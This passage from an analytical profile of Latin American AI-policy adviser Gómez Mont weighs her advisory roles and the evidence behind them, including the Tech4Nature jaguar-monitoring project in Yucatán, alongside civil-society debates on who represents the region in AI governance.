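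She barely mentions AI in the article, but at least two of her talks in 2024 were about it. In February she had a five-minute slot at the Cannes festival to speak about using AI to speed up action on climate and biodiversity. In April she joined an hour-long ITIF webinar on AI and carbon neutrality. *Harnessing AI for Carbon Neutrality* (Castro, 2024), which announced the webinar, gave examples such as smoother traffic, more efficient factories and better forecasts of supply and demand on the electricity grid. These were the organisers' examples and don't show what she argued. The other panellists came from the company Carbon Direct, the UN Development Programme and the chip maker NVIDIA, so C Minds was the only Latin American organisation on the panel.

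Castro's announcement left out the electricity and water that AI data centres use, a prominent concern in Latin America. Eighteen organisations endorsed Globethics' *Una gobernanza de la IA justa, soberana e inclusiva* (2026), a position paper by civil society and academic groups from the region. They want governments to count a system's water, energy and carbon footprint when judging whether it is trustworthy, and point out that companies are building data centres in places already short of water.

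### The IEEE, the IDB and UNICRI

Gómez Mont writes that she co-founded the Latin America circle of the IEEE's global initiative on AI ethics and was a high-level adviser on the association's regional strategy. The Org lists the advisory role as running from June 2020 to February 2021, so it began while she was helping to draft the UNESCO Recommendation. A regional circle could relay Latin American engineers' comments on draft standards or tell those engineers about the standards. It is unclear whether this circle did either, because neither profile names a document, meeting or standard that came out of it.

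Standards bodies are hard to influence from Latin America. The Globethics paper lists several obstacles, including few seats, little coordination within the region, less money than the leading countries, documents almost entirely in English, and technical work that requires long-term involvement. It names the IEEE, ISO and the UN's telecommunications agency as organizations where the region still needs a guaranteed part. An advisory role of about eight months is very unlikely to have changed that.

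The IDB set up fAIr LAC to promote the responsible use of AI in Latin America and the Caribbean. The Org lists Gómez Mont as an adviser on AI strategy and ethics to fAIr LAC and to the Green Engine, a programme of the bank's innovation arm, IDB Lab. She writes that C Minds was "helping develop" fAIr LAC and counts the IDB among her consulting clients, so she may have worked as a contractor as well as an adviser.

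The Mexican pilot, fAIr Jalisco, brought the regional initiative to the western state of Jalisco. Gómez Mont says she co-founded the pilot and calls it the first "living lab" in the Global South for social policy and social enterprise that use AI. A living lab tests ideas in everyday conditions with the people they are meant for. Her profile has no information on what the lab tested or what the bank learned from it. The IDB differs from the other bodies she has advised because Latin American and Caribbean governments are among its owners, so an adviser there isn't presenting the region's views to outsiders.

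Her claim about UNICRI, the UN's crime and justice research institute, is the least substantiated of the three. She writes that she is "currently collaborating" with it, the British embassy and others to connect Latin America to international AI governance. The statement is undated and includes no project or post, so it is safer to call this a collaboration than an advisory role.

### AI for Climate and the jaguars of Yucatán

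Gómez Mont founded AI for Climate to promote the use of new technology for the climate and biodiversity through local projects and "twin transition" policies, which combine digital and environmental aims. In November 2020, a jury at the Paris Peace Forum, a yearly meeting on global problems, chose it as one of ten projects to support for a year. According to the Paris Peace Forum (2020), the support included introductions to partners, help with fundraising and greater visibility. The "award" in her World Economic Forum profile was therefore a place in a support programme. The Paris Peace Forum chose the initiative again in November 2024, for support that allAfrica describes as non-financial.

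AI for Climate's best-documented work is Tech4Nature Mexico, a jaguar project in the Dzilam de Bravo State Reserve in Yucatán. It began in 2022 as part of a partnership between the Chinese technology company Huawei and the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN). C Minds runs it with Huawei, the IUCN, the state government, the Polytechnic University of Yucatán and local people. According to Huawei (2023), experts did not know before the project whether the reserve had any jaguars.

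According to the project description *Harnessing the power of AI and community centered approaches to monitor Jaguars* on PANORAMA, a website for sharing conservation methods, local people helped choose the monitoring sites. The team put 15 camera traps and 30 sound recorders in mangroves and forest where jaguars had appeared before. One of the guides who look after the equipment, Juan Castillo, comes from a family that used to kill jaguars to protect its cattle. He has since moved his herd out of the reserve.

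Engineering students at the university spent a school year building the image-recognition models. The tasks included picking out the pictures with a jaguar in them and telling individual jaguars apart by their unique spot patterns. The students had no experience with the species, so a biologist specialising in wild cats trained them and corrected their work. Because jaguars are rare, the students had few photographs to train the models on and had to collect more from other sources. For the sound recordings, the team used software that matches recorded calls to known species, and local experts checked the results.

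The partners report 93% precision for the image model, which means that about seven in every hundred pictures it labelled as a jaguar would show something else. Precision does not measure how many jaguars the model missed. It is also unclear whether the figure refers to detecting a jaguar or to recognising a particular one, which is harder.

*From data to impact* (Cervera, 2026) covers the longest period of results, reporting three jaguars in the first year and 16 by the fourth. Regina Cervera coordinates the project for C Minds. Huawei announced five jaguars in May 2023, three adults and two cubs, so Cervera's three may be the adults. The count was seven in July 2024 and had reached 16 by April 2025, when the local news site Yucatán Ahora reported it. It was still 16 in May 2026 (Tech4Nature, 2026).

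These counts establish that jaguars live in the reserve, and the cubs suggest that they breed there, which is useful to a government deciding what to protect. The counts do not show that the population grew, because the team had 26 cameras by 2026, up from 15, and had been watching for longer.

Cervera also presents the reserve's enlargement from 69,000 to 104,000 hectares as an effect of the project. The Yucatan Times' *Yucatan will have two new natural protected areas* (2024) traces it to a commitment by the state's then governor, Mauricio Vila Dosal, to protect more than 30% of Yucatán by 2030. The commitment dated from the 2022 UN biodiversity conference in Montreal and also meant enlarging a second reserve, Puuc. The state therefore had reasons other than the cameras in Dzilam to expand its reserves, although the jaguars probably strengthened the case.

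Another premature claim appears in the Paris Peace Forum's *AI for Climate and Biodiversity*, which credits the project with getting reserves in the Yucatán Peninsula onto the IUCN Green List, a global standard for well-run protected areas. In April 2026, Cervera listed the Green List process for Dzilam among the work still to be done that year.

The project's partners presented it at a UN conference on migratory species in Brazil in March 2026, and in May the GSMA, the mobile phone industry's trade body, gave it a Latin American award for social impact. Most of the published results come from the partners, one of which, Huawei, sells the cloud service that processes the images and recordings.

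### NaturaTech LAC and the market for nature

According to the Cannes biography, Gómez Mont co-founded NaturaTech LAC with IDB Lab in 2024 to use new technology to speed up conservation in Latin America and the Caribbean. This partnership gives her good access to the bank but makes her a less independent judge of its work.

NaturaTech LAC mostly connects investors with conservation projects. It was one of seven partners in the Nature Returns Challenge, a World Economic Forum competition to find early-stage investors with new ways of funding nature. It also helped the city government of Cali, the IDB and the British government hold the first Global Biodiversity Week in September 2025. Gómez Mont's article, written within weeks of the event and so too early to report results, described two initiatives that started there: the CEIBA Council, which is meant to shape how Latin America governs innovation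 for biodiversity and to raise money for it, and Nature500 Startups, a platform for young companies.

The jaguar project may become part of this market. The Paris Peace Forum lists the project's next steps as an alliance for jaguar corridors across Latin America and a way for indigenous communities to sell biodiversity credits. Buyers of these credits pay for a measured gain in nature, so someone has to prove that the gain is real. Software that recognises individual jaguars could supply some of that proof, but it would also raise the question of who owns the data and who gets the money. The Globethics paper calls for communities' consent, and a share of the profits for them, when others use their languages and culture in AI. It does not discuss wildlife data, but a community that maintains the cameras could make a similar claim.

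illuminem also describes Gómez Mont as a "United Nations Climate Change COP Impact Maker", COP being the yearly UN climate conference. The site's 2025 feature on the initiative presents it as a celebration of people who are making a difference on climate change. The title is therefore an honour and gives her no seat from which to advise the conference.

### Who speaks for Latin America

Latin America and the Caribbean have 33 countries and hundreds of indigenous languages, so a few invited experts cannot represent the whole region. Two recent documents support this objection, although neither is about Gómez Mont.

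Mendes (2024), in *Inteligencia artificial, derechos humanos y justicia social*, summarised three days of debate among Latin American academics and activists in Rio de Janeiro. The digital rights group Derechos Digitales organised the meeting with several research networks. The report calls civil society's participation in international AI forums "artificial". The participants found that these forums are generally open to civil society, but that it is unclear how anyone's participation affects the outcome. Travel costs and language keep many activists away, companies and governments dominate the debates, and some of the bargaining happens in secret.

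The Globethics paper's proposals go further. Its editors consulted 30 organisations from ten countries, as well as regional and international groups, before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. They argued that participation should be a binding condition of AI governance, with independent funding, real access to information and the right to request an audit when the risks are serious, so that civil society would have a permanent place without needing an invitation.

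The case for invited experts is that they can bring in regional experience before governments negotiate, when a text is easiest to change. Some of the best evidence for this is in Mendes's own report, which describes the Global Partnership on AI as made up mostly of Global North countries and says that pressure from civil society nevertheless advanced its debates on gender and diversity. The example is the report on equality that Paola Ricaurte Quijano co-led. She spoke at the Rio meeting and co-wrote the preface to Mendes's report, so this is partly a participant's view of her own work.

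Gómez Mont's roles give the argument less support. She was involved early at UNESCO, but the mention of Latin America disappeared from the draft while her group was still revising it. Her profiles do not show that her IEEE role led to any exchange in either direction.

The jaguar project is a better example of local experience reaching an international level. Forest knowledge from guides like Castillo determined where the cameras went, and the partners took the findings to the March 2026 conference in Brazil, where governments adopted a regional plan for jaguars, led by Mexico and Brazil. Cervera writes that such a plan depends on the kind of evidence the project collected, though she does not claim that the delegates used it. The findings reached the conference through fieldwork with a state government, the IUCN and Huawei, without anyone needing a seat on an expert group.

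Critics would still question the project. Ricaurte Quijano told the Rio meeting that people should ask whether technology is the right way to tackle a problem and, if it is, whether it has to be proprietary. Cameras and sound recorders are a sensible way to study a rare animal in dense forest. The answer to the second question is mixed, because the project's data platform, BioScanner, is open to anyone, but the partners process their data on Huawei's cloud.

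The critics do not represent the whole region either. Only one of the 18 organisations that endorsed the Globethics paper, Digital Action, is listed under Mexico, and C Minds did not endorse it. The paper's coordinator, Paola Galvez Callirgos, belongs to a group within UNESCO's Women4Ethical AI, the platform on whose steering committee Gómez Mont has sat, so the critics and the invited experts overlap to some extent. But the paper names its supporters, so anyone can see whose position it is, while an expert who serves in a personal capacity does not have to disclose whom she consulted, if anyone.
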